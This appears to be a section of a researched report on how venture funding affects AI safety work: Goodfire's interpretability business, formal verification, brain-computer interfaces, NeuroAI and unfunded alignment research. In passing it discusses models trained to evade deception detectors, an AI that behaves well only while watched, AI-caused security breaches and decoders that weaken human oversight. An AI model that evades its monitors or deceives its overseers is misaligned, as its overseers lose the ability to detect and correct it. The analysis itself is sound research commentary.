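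Many safety researchers would therefore reserve interpretability for checking finished models, as a teacher keeps exam questions out of lessons. McGrath notes that Amodei proposed something similar in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei heads Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire, and critics now say Goodfire is putting the use he favoured at risk.

McGrath acknowledges the tension. His main suggestion is to use one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a final test can be slow and thorough because it happens once. For example, a developer could use sparse autoencoders during training, then give AI agents several days to investigate the finished model by other means.

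This works only if the two sets of tools fail for different reasons. If each misses 10% of deceptions and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will escape both, but if they miss the same deceptions, the full 10% may escape. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share one assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He says that all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training a frontier model.

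Other researchers defend the work without necessarily defending Goodfire. One reply in the same discussion took no view of the company, but suggested that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards could be very helpful for building safe superintelligence. The writer compared this to compassion, which may depend on an innate reward in the human brain. Defenders also point out that all training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, and that judging a model only by its words can teach it to say the right things for the wrong reasons. They think experiments should determine whether a particular detector survives training.

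The quality of the detectors also matters. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote in October that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. If he is right, interpretability isn't yet a dependable final test, so training on it would do less to reduce its value as a test. But developers who understand so little would also struggle to notice what their training had broken.

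The defenders have the better case for research on small models. A team could build one with a known deceptive habit, train it against one detector, and see whether other detectors still find the habit, which would cost little and endanger nobody. The critics are more convincing about frontier models, because a laboratory under commercial pressure may adopt a method that improves its product before anyone has shown that detectors still work on models trained that way. Goodfire sells to teams that build frontier systems, so its own caution may not determine how its customers use what they learn.

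### Investors, customers or founders?

| Date | Money | Research and products |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $50 million Series A | Ember, and early work on a DNA model |
| 28 January 2026 | | New markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease |
| 5 February 2026 | $150 million Series B | McGrath's essay on intentional design |
| 11 February 2026 | | Hallucination experiment |
| March 2026 | | Paper on whether models' written reasoning is partly for show |
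| June 2026 | | A way to monitor whether a model can tell it is being tested, and a tool for inspecting training data |
| September 2026 | | Tracing of unwanted behaviour to single training examples |
| October and November 2026 | Reports of a possible sale to OpenAI | Work arguing that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought |

Goodfire's hallucination experiment must have begun before the Series B was announced, so earlier money paid for it. The results and McGrath's essay came out within a week of the announcement, which might suggest that the new round paid for the change of direction, but startups like to publish their best results around a funding announcement. The new investors can't have caused work that was already complete, though Goodfire may have chosen some of it with the next round in mind.

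The founders had talked about both new uses long before. In its Series A announcement, Goodfire promised new ways to train models and discover knowledge inside them. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho that came out before the Series B, covers using interpretability to choose training data, and its summary describes turning AI development from "witchcraft" into engineering. The scientific work goes back even further, to DeepMind, where McGrath helped extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, and teach them to a grandmaster. Goodfire has since examined a model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's.

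The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* introduced intentional design as Goodfire's new research pillar in March 2026. The idea already existed, and the company was giving it more people and attention.

Customers probably influenced that choice. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, call post-training "the first big wedge", meaning the way into the market. Post-training is the stage when developers turn a general model into a useful assistant. Many companies adapt models for their own purposes and will pay to do it better, but few will pay for an inspection that doesn't improve the product.

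Investors add pressure through the price they pay. For those who bought in at $1.25 billion to triple their money, Goodfire would have to be worth $3.75 billion, before accounting for dilution. At 15 times revenue, the low end of the usual range for AI security companies, that would take $250 million in annual sales. If ten laboratories each paid $5 million a year for inspections, Goodfire would make $50 million, a fifth of what it needs. Inspection alone clearly won't support the valuation, so the founders have a reason to work on training or drug discovery without a board member telling them to.

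Yet the large funding rounds haven't ended research with little obvious commercial value. In a 26,000-word essay, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata returned to Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, and researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that neural networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata argues that this neuron responded to a V shape that both share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

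*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire study of language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have a single purpose. This is basic research that a university might do, although it could eventually help Goodfire's customers.

The most likely explanation for the shift is that the founders supplied the ideas, customers made the training work more attractive than inspection, and investors funded all of it on a scale that required a large market. Of Goodfire's investors, Anthropic had the clearest safety reasons for joining, but its chief executive's published view pointed towards independent testing, so it is hard to attribute the shift to Anthropic's beliefs.

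### OpenAI's interest

Goodfire then attracted a potential buyer that did care about inspection. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata's study of a neuron that responds to cats and cars may have added more to Goodfire's value than many of its commercial projects.

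A $5 billion sale would have priced Goodfire at four times its February valuation. If the Series B investors bought 12% of the company ($150 million ÷ $1.25 billion), they would have received $600 million within a year. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire refused to sell because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. Goodfire will still work with OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names it as one of four outside assessors.

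The refusal is some evidence that investors hadn't forced Goodfire to prioritize a quick profit. It is weaker evidence that the founders put safety first, because they and their investors may expect a higher price later. "More valuable" could mean more useful to the world, more expensive, or both.

The talks are also some evidence against the claim that only training tools can justify a large valuation. After a frightening failure, one laboratory was willing to consider paying billions for people who might explain it. An investor who had backed interpretability purely out of concern about AI would have made an excellent return on a sale. But a business can't easily plan around a rival's emergencies, and few other laboratories could afford such a price.

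To show that venture money changed the research, someone would need Goodfire's project plans from before and after each funding round. The strongest evidence would be a project that the founders ranked highly for safety but dropped because it had no customer. Unpublished results would also matter. If Goodfire had found that training ruined a detector and withheld the result while selling the method, that would be far more serious than a change in emphasis.

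A comparison over time, like the one suggested for EF's intakes, would also help. If university groups without venture investors moved towards training as fast as Goodfire did, most of the change would reflect the direction of the whole field. If they didn't, venture money or the customers that came with it would explain the change much better. Studying interpretability companies that rely on sales and have never taken outside investment, if any exist, could help separate those two influences.

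### Formal verification: the same question with less history

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. For example, the specification for a program that moves money between two accounts might require that the total never changes and neither balance falls below zero. If the two balances and the payment are each stored as a 64-bit number, there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible combinations. Nobody can test them all, but a proof can cover every one, and a separate program can check each step of the proof.

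Proofs of this kind have traditionally taken scarce experts a long time to write, so developers have mostly reserved them for software whose failure could do great harm, such as aircraft controls. AI could make them much cheaper by writing both the program and the proof. The customer wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a sound proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

Formal verification avoids the main problem with using interpretability in training. A developer can reward an AI model for passing the proof checker millions of times without making the checker less reliable. The weak point is the specification. The specification above would allow a program that does nothing, since the total would never change and no balance would fall, and an AI trained to satisfy it might produce that program.

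No one can yet write a complete specification for honesty or good intentions, so verification can't show that a large language model is aligned. But it can help make the software around the model trustworthy. For example, a company could prove that the program controlling an agent's permissions never lets the agent pay an unapproved supplier. That guarantee would hold even if the agent were deceptive and very good at finding software flaws, as long as the specification was right and there were no flaws to exploit elsewhere, such as in the hardware.

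In two recent investments in this field, Jaan Tallinn's firm Metaplanet backed a $2.2 million round for Sequent, and &Truth raised a $70 million seed round, about 32 times as much. If an engineer costs $275,000 a year, Sequent's round would pay four engineers for two years, while &Truth's would pay more than 120 for the same period or buy a great deal of computing power.

The amounts raised could lead to different products even if the investors agreed about everything. Suppose each round bought 20% of the company, which would value Sequent at $11 million and &Truth at $350 million. Ignoring later dilution, a tenfold return would require a sale at $110 million for Sequent and $3.5 billion for &Truth. Sequent could therefore do well with a specialised tool for a few hundred customers, but &Truth needs something that a large part of the software industry will use.

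Metaplanet's concern with long-term survival might still affect the research, but banks, chipmakers and laboratories can all use much the same proof tools, and the firm promises founders that it won't interfere.

The specifications that each company writes first will reveal more than its funding announcements. A proof that payment software never loses money has obvious buyers, but there are very few for a proof that an AI agent can't open an unauthorised network connection from inside a laboratory's test environment, though one might have helped OpenAI in July. If Sequent works on the second kind of problem while better-funded companies choose the first, that would suggest its backer's concerns had influenced the product. If they all start with banks, the investment thesis will have had little effect beyond determining who got funded.

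## Neurotechnology: when does a brain-technology investment count as AI safety?

The first customers for brain implants are patients, and neurotechnology companies raise most of their money to treat conditions such as blindness, paralysis and pain. Some founders and funds also present neurotechnology as protection against AI. Most of them mean brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain activity and use software to turn it into commands. They hope a fast enough link between brain and computer would let people keep up with AI. Some neuroscientists would rather use brain recordings to design safer AI. Lionheart Ventures, which invests in both AI and mental health, hopes that people with better mental health will make wiser decisions about technology.

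### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 and has long cited AI as one of his reasons. He argues that people already depend on computers but can send them instructions only as fast as two thumbs can type on a phone. A much faster connection, in his view, could let a person use AI almost as part of the mind.

Altman's *The Merge* (2017) makes a stronger claim, that merging with AI is "probably our best-case scenario". He expects superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and he argues that people and AI will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant species and only one can be. The Nation (2026) interprets this as an argument about survival, in which people either join with the machines or give way to them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world unless they fuse with machines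 faster.

The last step is weak because a fast connection doesn't give two parties the same goals. An honest manager can share an office for years with an accountant who is embezzling. If an AI's goals differed from its user's, a direct link to the user's brain might serve the AI's goals more than the user's. Altman also counted close friendship with a chatbot as a possible form of merging, which requires no neurotechnology.

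Buterin's version is more cautious. In his 2023 essay, he hoped BCIs would cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, so that people could stay involved in each decision instead of handing all the planning to an AI. This requires the person to understand each decision well enough to object, but not to match the AI's intelligence.

Timing is a problem for both versions. In 2025, Altman imagined superintelligence taking the world from a materials breakthrough one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next year" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). If inventing the interface requires superintelligence, the interface will come too late to protect people while superintelligence is arriving. By Buterin's reasoning about the order of inventions, that would remove most of its defensive value.

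### Is communication the bottleneck?

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A 2016 accident had left him paralysed from the neck down, and he had been using a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE cover story, describes how a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, which controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

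Engineers measure this kind of control in bits per second. Picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second in a game of this type, while its own engineers scored about 10. A 2019 comparison of 17 languages found that ordinary speech carries roughly 39. Implants that decode attempted speech are faster than cursor control. Two American teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, but people talk at about 160. These devices can transform the life of someone who can't speak or move, but they would have slowed down someone who can.

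Keeping pace with AI would take far more. Suppose one person supervises 100 AI agents that each write 50 words a second. Together the agents produce 5,000 words a second, while a fast reader takes in about five. A link 100 times faster than reading would still leave 90% of the output unread.

A faster link into the brain might not speed up reading much. By one common estimate, the eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, and people read slowly mainly because understanding takes time.

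The case is better for sending instructions out from the brain, but the gain is limited. If an engineer spends 50 minutes of each hour reading and thinking and ten minutes typing, a link that made typing instant would let her do 20% more work (60 ÷ 50 = 1.2). *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes such a day in unusual detail. Bashkansky joined Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. In an imagined morning in 2027, a headband picks up Bashkansky's reactions to an agent's work and sends them back as requests to relabel a chart or rewrite a paragraph. The agent has been working for more than a day, and Bashkansky needs about ten seconds to look at each item, so the headband saves typing but the agent still has to wait for a person to review its work.

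Bashkansky describes AI in this future as a "natural, joyful extension of you" rather than a clever colleague you struggle to keep up with. That would be pleasant and perhaps profitable, but it would make AI safer only if the wearer also noticed more of the agent's mistakes.

### Money for medicine and money for merging

PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) tracks 31 companies with $4.32 billion of recorded financing. The table lists the latest funding rounds of five of them.

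| Company | Latest round | Investors include | Medical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $650 million, June 2025 | Founders Fund | 21 trial patients by early 2026 |
| Science | $400 million, November 2026 | Khosla Ventures, Tenet Healthcare, Y Combinator | Sight-restoring implant available in Germany |
| Precision Neuroscience | $250 million, September 2026 | Pershing Square, B Capital, ARK Invest | Clinical programmes under way |
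| Merge Labs | $252 million, January 2026 | OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell | Early research |
| Gestala | About $62 million, July 2026 | HongShan, Sinovation Ventures | First patient data due at the end of 2026 |

Science and Precision raised money for medicine. Max Hodak, a former president of Neuralink, co-founded Science, whose PRIMA implant helps people with age-related macular degeneration recover some sight. Its $400 million round valued the company at $3.5 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*, reports that the money will help bring PRIMA from Europe to the United States. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) explains that Science wants to use an American exemption for devices that treat rare conditions, and argues that advanced degeneration in both eyes is rare enough to qualify.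 The exemption covers conditions affecting at most about 8,000 Americans a year, so the regulator's definition of a rare disease is shaping this product much more than any forecast about AI.

Precision will spend its Series D money on clinical programmes and on selling its implant, according to *Precision Neuroscience Raised $250 Million Series D* (2026). The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman co-led the round through Pershing Square and the Ackman Oxman Institute, which also invested in Science. Dina (2026), in *'The brain can recover'*, gives a valuation of just over $1 billion. B Capital also took part, seven months after leading a $150 million round for Goodfire, which reads artificial neural networks. Despite that shared investor, Precision's stated plans for the money do not mention AI safety.

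Synchron, another implant company, raised $200 million in November 2025 and is planning the large trial it needs for approval.

Gestala is developing a brain-computer interface that uses ultrasound from outside the skull. Its founder, Peng Lei, chose ultrasound partly because a device that needs no surgery can win approval sooner, according to *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”* (钱, 2026). The first product will treat chronic pain. Peng wants to move from hospital devices to home devices and then to consumer electronics, and to build a company worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars within 10 to 15 years. Chinese brain-computer interface companies raised more than 5 billion yuan (over $700 million) in the first half of 2026.

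Neuralink is harder to classify, because Musk talks about AI while the company treats paralysed people. Recent buyers of its shares may not care about either. 金融界's *投资者争相买入马斯克旗下资产* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that private share sales implied a value of $29–42 billion. One venture capitalist's limited partners kept asking to buy "at any price". The report links this demand to enthusiasm for Musk's companies after SpaceX listed in June. Oman's sovereign wealth fund had also invested in May. Musk's goal was 1,000 implants by the end of 2026. Neuralink had 21 patients early in the year, so reaching that goal would have taken nearly 90 operations a month.

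Only Merge Labs raised its money chiefly for a future with AI. Its $252 million seed round was about 50 times the size of Promptfoo's and reportedly valued the company at about $850 million, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. Altman co-founded the company in a personal capacity. Yet OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) makes no argument about AI risk. It presents brain-computer interfaces as a way for "anyone to seamlessly interact with AI", which an AI company would want from any new way to use its products.

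The founders' own reasons are more personal. Alex Blania told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that thinking about artificial general intelligence had convinced him that such a device was as important as the AI, because it would make the technology "meaningful to us". He wants people to be more creative and understand more, which is a reason to want the device even if AI posed no danger.

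Merge has 6% of the money in PL Neuro's index and Neuralink has 29%. Even if all of that money counted as a bet on merging, companies with other aims would have nearly two-thirds of the total. Science and Precision alone raised $880 million in 2026, three and a half times as much as Merge.

### Learning safety from the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and often cooperate. If researchers knew how the brain does this, they might build the same abilities into AI, without anyone having to wear a device while using it. The paper assesses eight ways to try.

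Robust vision is the most concrete proposal. A few stickers on a stop sign can fool an image-recognition system but not a human driver. Researchers could record how an animal's visual neurons respond to thousands of pictures, train an artificial network to predict those responses, and study the network to learn what makes the animal's vision hard to fool. Others would train AI directly on brain data so that it groups things the way people do.

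A more ambitious proposal is to find out what the brain rewards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks human motives begin with fairly simple inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He proposes working out how the circuits behind social and moral feelings operate, then building an edited version into AI. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Mineault and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who gives to charity may be compassionate or may enjoy being admired. An AI with the second motive would behave well only while people were watching, a failure that safety researchers fear.

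Critics could also object that people are a poor model of safety, since they fight wars and show prejudice. Mineault and colleagues agree that copying a whole mind would copy its vices, so they propose copying selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. Selecting features is sensible for vision, where researchers can test one ability at a time, but much harder for moral feelings, because loyalty to friends and hostility to strangers may come from the same circuits.

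The roadmap acknowledges its largest practical problem, a lack of data. The number of neurons that electrodes can record has doubled about every 5.2 years, while AI computing power doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, over seven years electrode recording would grow 2.5-fold and AI computing power between 340-fold and 16,000-fold. The roadmap calls for a concerted effort to shorten the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would raise their seven-year growth to 11-fold, still far below that of AI computing power.

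This is the best safety argument for investing in better brain interfaces, but most of today's implants record from the wrong places to test Byrnes's idea. They reach only a few millimetres into the brain, usually in areas that control movement or speech, whereas the hypothalamus lies deep inside. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres, so Merge's technology might one day help. A company would also have to record people making social choices, not just moving cursors, and share the recordings with safety researchers. It would have reasons not to share them, because they would be private medical information and commercially valuable.

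Mineault works at the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, and the roadmap is partly aimed at other funders. It proposes that a national laboratory, a nonprofit or an ambitious startup run the large data projects, so venture capital is one of several ways to pay for them.

Using neuroscience to interpret AI does not require new implants. Sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding tools that Goodfire uses, resemble a method neuroscientists already had. Researchers can inspect and edit every connection in an artificial network, while neuroscientists work with noisy samples of a brain they can hardly alter. The roadmap acknowledges that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights, and suggests that neuroscience now has more to gain from the exchange than AI research does.

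### Can better mental health make AI safer?

Lionheart's argument has more steps. A treatment must work, it must improve patients' judgement as well as their mood, and the better judgement must affect decisions about AI.

Suppose 10,000 people make the decisions that matter most for AI, and 1,000 of them have a condition that a new treatment could relieve. If a tenth of those with the condition take the treatment, it reaches 100 decision-makers. Some may then think more clearly about risk, while others may feel more confident in plans that were already reckless. Lionheart could reply that it cares about the judgement of society as a whole, including voters. That group is much larger, but each person in it has much less influence on AI.

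The argument also doesn't distinguish Lionheart's investments, such as Cognigenics and NeuroBionics, from those of other investors. Gestala hopes to treat chronic pain first, then depression, anxiety and addiction, and its investors didn't cite AI safety as a reason for funding it. By Lionheart's reasoning, Gestala would count as an AI safety company too.

Treating depression is worthwhile whatever happens with AI. But patients and insurers already want these treatments, so Lionheart's belief about wisdom will rarely decide whether somebody develops one. The safety claim would be more credible if a trial measured judgement as well as symptoms, for example by testing whether treated patients became better at forecasting or harder to manipulate.

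### Grants and consulting profits

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, starts from AI safety. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* invites work on brain-aligned AI models, secure interfaces between people and AI, and "lo-fi" brain emulations, which are rough computer models of a brain that researchers could build sooner than an exact copy. Supporters of emulation hope that software based on a human mind would share human values.

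Foresight Institute lists a project on whether BCIs could, within about five years, help people supervise advanced AI in real time and intervene faster. Investors who back merging humans with AI should want this question answered first. A faster stop command may not help much, because "stop" is a single bit that a button can already send, and knowing when to press the button is harder.

*Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* lists Foresight's grants at $10,000 to more than $300,000, from a yearly pool of $4.5–5.5 million for four subjects. If neurotechnology got a quarter of that pool, about $1.25 million, Merge's seed round would equal 200 years of its funding. Foresight has warned applicants that it is changing the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. In its 2026 wording, which Granted AI reproduces, Foresight still justifies brain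 research by "humanity's defensive position as AI advances", but lists it alongside longevity and molecular nanotechnology.

Governments fund much of the underlying science for medical reasons. An American health agency awarded the Salk Institute up to $41.3 million over five and a half years to develop sonogenetics, which adds proteins to chosen cells so that they respond to ultrasound. That is up to about $7.5 million a year, more than Foresight's entire pool. Merge is pursuing a related combination of ultrasound and proteins.

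AE Studio, a Los Angeles consultancy, pays for its research with profits from building software for clients, without outside investors. AE Studio's *Brain Computer Interface* describes the original plan, in which consulting profits would fund internal startups that would generate more capital to invest. The company has sold one of these startups for millions of dollars, and it also donates 5% of its revenue to charity.

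From about 2019, AE Studio researched brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) because it believed they were the best long-term way to increase people's control over their lives. It hoped they would also enhance human intelligence enough to help solve alignment. After OpenAI released a series of much better language models, AE Studio concluded that BCIs were unlikely to develop fast enough, and in 2022 it began moving its own research to alignment.

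AE Studio is the clearest case in this field of a company changing direction because of a safety argument. It had BCI expertise and a reputation to protect, but it still switched when its forecast changed. A venture-backed implant company would find that very hard, because its investors paid for an implant and its patients depend on one. But consulting profits can't fund an implant. A consultancy that earned $20 million a year and put 15% of it into research would need more than 140 years to match the $430 million that Precision has raised.

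Sumner Norman has worked under several of these kinds of funding. He was AE Studio's chief neuroscientist when Freeman interviewed him for *Brain–computer interfaces*. He later co-founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that developed ultrasound BCIs and worked mostly on mental health. He began to think that a startup could spread the technology more widely, and after a journalist put him in touch with Altman in 2024, he co-founded Merge Labs. Consulting profits and nonprofit money therefore supported some of the people and ideas behind Merge before it had investors.

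### Slow trials and new risks

AE Studio's reason for leaving is also the main objection to merging as a safety plan. Peng points out that Neuralink has spent ten years and $1 billion without earning revenue. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, reporting on an article in Nature, estimates that Merge's ultrasound approach will take decades to develop. Most of what Merge needs doesn't yet exist in a usable form. For example, no gene therapy can spread its proteins widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 each, equipping a million people would cost $300 billion and leave more than 99.9% of humanity without the device.

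Supporters reply that medicine is the right place to start, because patients have the most to gain from early devices and the best reason to accept the risks. Norman thinks the technologies that restore lost abilities will later add new ones. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research. Both may be right, but faster research doesn't make patients heal faster or shorten the years of follow-up needed to show whether an implant is safe. Headbands like Conduit's avoid surgery and could arrive much sooner, though they pick up weaker signals.

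Brain interfaces also create risks. The Conversation's *Can AI read our minds* raises privacy concerns and names advertisers as likely beneficiaries of neural data. A headband that records someone's thoughts about a chart could also reveal that he was bored, frightened or attracted to a colleague. Devices that stimulate the brain are more worrying. One that could alter moods would give whoever controlled it a powerful means of persuasion, which Buterin counts among the ways an AI could take over.

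Brain interfaces could also weaken human oversight of AI. Brain signals are noisy, so the software guesses what the wearer meant, partly from what that person is likely to say. OpenAI wants AI systems to interpret intent from "limited and noisy signals". Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a database, and the decoder reads a vague thought as approval. The decoder, itself an AI, would then have authorised the agent's action, but the decision would be attributed to the wearer. If the decoder were right 99% of the time and the wearer made 200 decisions a day, it would misread about two a day.

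Engineers could reduce these dangers by keeping the recordings on the device and requiring a separate physical confirmation for serious actions. But the companies are selling speed, and every confirmation slows the wearer down.

### What would show that safety guides the engineering?

Investors in any of these companies could add a safety rationale after they invest. Altman doesn't quite fit that pattern, because he published his safety argument more than eight years before Merge announced its funding, and the announcement didn't include it. He also runs one of the companies building the AI that people would need to keep up with, so he could profit from both the problem and the remedy.

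A company could test the merging argument by asking trained people to supervise AI agents through 10,000 routine actions with 100 harmful ones hidden among them. Half the supervisors would use a keyboard and half a BCI, with the same time limit. If the keyboard group stopped 60 of the harmful actions and the BCI group stopped 80, without blocking more routine actions by mistake, the BCI would have improved oversight. If both groups stopped 60 but the BCI group finished in half the time, the company would have a productivity tool.

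The design would also show whether a company took its safety argument seriously. Suppose a decoder can recognise the wearer's approval in half a second with 99% accuracy, or in three seconds with 99.99%. A company that took safety seriously would use the slower setting for any action the wearer couldn't undo, even if reviewers then complained that a rival's headset felt faster. If it wanted to sell speed, it would use the faster setting for everything.

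## Which safety work venture capital leaves unfunded

Venture funds buy very little equity in safety work that has no obvious customer, and an investor's beliefs about AI risk do little to change that. Such work includes basic research on aligning superhuman AI, free public tests of dangerous abilities, and protection for third parties whom an AI attack might hurt. Brain implants, by contrast, can be sold to patients, and filters for AI agents can be sold to banks. Safe Superintelligence is the big exception, but its investors were buying a share of a possible superintelligence along with the research to make it safe.

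### Why it is hard to charge for

Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that companies earn money only from "excludable goods for users who can pay". A good is excludable if the seller can withhold it from people who haven't paid. The article urges founders to consider starting companies, which makes the exceptions it lists somewhat more credible. These include research for publication, public advocacy, and watchdogs, which shouldn't take money from the laboratories they watch.

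Open tests of AI models are an example of safety work that venture capital leaves unfunded. In January 2024, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks directed $190,000 from Manifund to a project that hired consultants to write 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, in fields such as biological weapons and hacking. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says this is now the standard test for researchers who try to make models forget such knowledge. A company could have charged for access, but a standard test is useful because researchers can compare their results, so each one who refused to pay would have made it less useful to the rest.

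Alignment theory is also hard for venture capital to fund because nobody knows how long it will take. Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on it, says all of its research bets could fail. Even a successful proof would earn investors little once it was published.

Alignment tools are excludable, but the few laboratories that need them could build their own.

### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask their system to repeat an experiment from a published paper with one change, and it would write the code, run the experiment and report the results. They expected AI to speed up research of every kind and feared that safety research would fall behind unless someone built tools for it.

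Coordinal Research began as a plan for a nonprofit. Its original pitch listed four risks: AI might not yet be good enough, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, and the tools might speed up dangerous work. It didn't mention the risk that an AI laboratory might build the same tools first.

Coordinal's founders spent much of early 2025 applying for grants without success. Then a funder who had turned Mehta down came back, and donations through Manifund reached $125,062, including one payment of $85,000. When Coordinal became a for-profit company, Mehta told the donors that their money was now a "most favoured nation" SAFE, the kind that EF used. Coordinal's seed investment therefore came from charitable donations, and Manifund would return any proceeds to the donors' balances on its site.

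Mehta estimates that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors. If $60,000 was left for salaries, it would have paid two founders $5,000 a month each for six months in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

In September 2025, the founders joined an accelerator run by the venture firm Fifty Years and tried to appeal to investors by building a product for overseeing AI agents. Mehta says that everyone in the accelerator's AI safety group found that most of the for-profit safety work investors will fund is security middleware, such as filters and logs. Founders had to either give up much of their safety aim to get strong funding or live on grants and fellowships until they had a product that people wanted. This is one founder's account of one group, but it fits the risk-focused funds' portfolios, which consist mostly of security and assurance companies.

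The founders split up in October, and Mehta's partnership with a second co-founder ended in January. Mehta then spent about $30,000 on computing to show that the system worked. On RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluator METR, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. A score of 1 matches a reference solution. Mehta also asked Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, for $1 million to fund three engineers, some contractors, a part-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing for a year. Coefficient Giving declined in April 2026, citing a lack of research experience, and Mehta wound the company down.

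### Bad luck, bad choices or a bad market?

Mehta accepts much of the blame. Mehta ran the organisation, did research and built cloud infrastructure, often alone. Mehta rarely showed the work to anyone, and a friend who finally tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta also refused to give grant-makers numerical estimates of how much the project would reduce the risk from AI. Mehta now thinks the benchmark tests should have come six to ten months earlier.

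Coordinal might have won a grant if it had made better choices. Within three months of the rejection, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, which also plans to automate much of its alignment research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this the organization's largest AI safety grant. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, and its staff include researchers from the British government's alignment team. Coefficient Giving was willing to pay for automated safety research, at 160 times the price, when the people doing it had a stronger record.

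But better choices would probably not have attracted venture money for the same work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overtook an early version of Mehta's software and gained a feature that did much the same job as a tool Mehta had written for managing several agents. Newer models soon matched or beat the RE-Bench results. A more disciplined team might have reached customers sooner, but it would still have been competing with the company that supplied its AI model. Its best chance of surviving as a business was the agent-oversight product, which was middleware.

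### When the customer wants only the by-product

An earlier startup, AISafety.com, tried to produce research by running an ordinary business. Søren Elverlin and three colleagues planned to automate office work with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and collect data on where it failed. They suspected that such models couldn't reason strategically, which would affect how soon AI might become dangerous. For example, if a customer asked for delivery slightly earlier than the company could manage, a human employee would bend the rules to win a profitable order, but the team couldn't get GPT-3 to do so.

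Elverlin put in $55,000 and took no salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, added $50,000. A large company paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project to check Word documents, which produced none of the data Elverlin wanted. The next project, sorting the company's email, might have produced some. The company's staff liked the demonstration, but its automation department had started a rival project and the sale fell through. Microsoft was also preparing to add language models to Office. Then GPT-4 came out, and tests suggested that GPT-3 had failed only because it was a weak model. Elverlin closed the business in spring 2023, after 18 months.

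Elverlin blames a lack of sales skill for part of this, and the research idea turned out to be wrong, which can happen under any kind of funding. But the customer's priorities would have been a problem even if the idea had been right. The customer wanted its email sorted and had no use for the research, so it could switch to its own software at no loss. To avoid encouraging faster AI progress, Elverlin also kept the startup as quiet as possible, which put off both investors and customers.

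### Thibodeau's test

While still at Coordinal, Thibodeau asked other safety researchers how to tell whether a startup does more good than harm. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* is more a set of questions than a finished test. One is whether a company that brought powerful AI slightly closer would still be worthwhile if it solved a central alignment problem. Another is whether some products are harmful whatever the founders intend. Thibodeau complained of getting opposite answers from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month apart.

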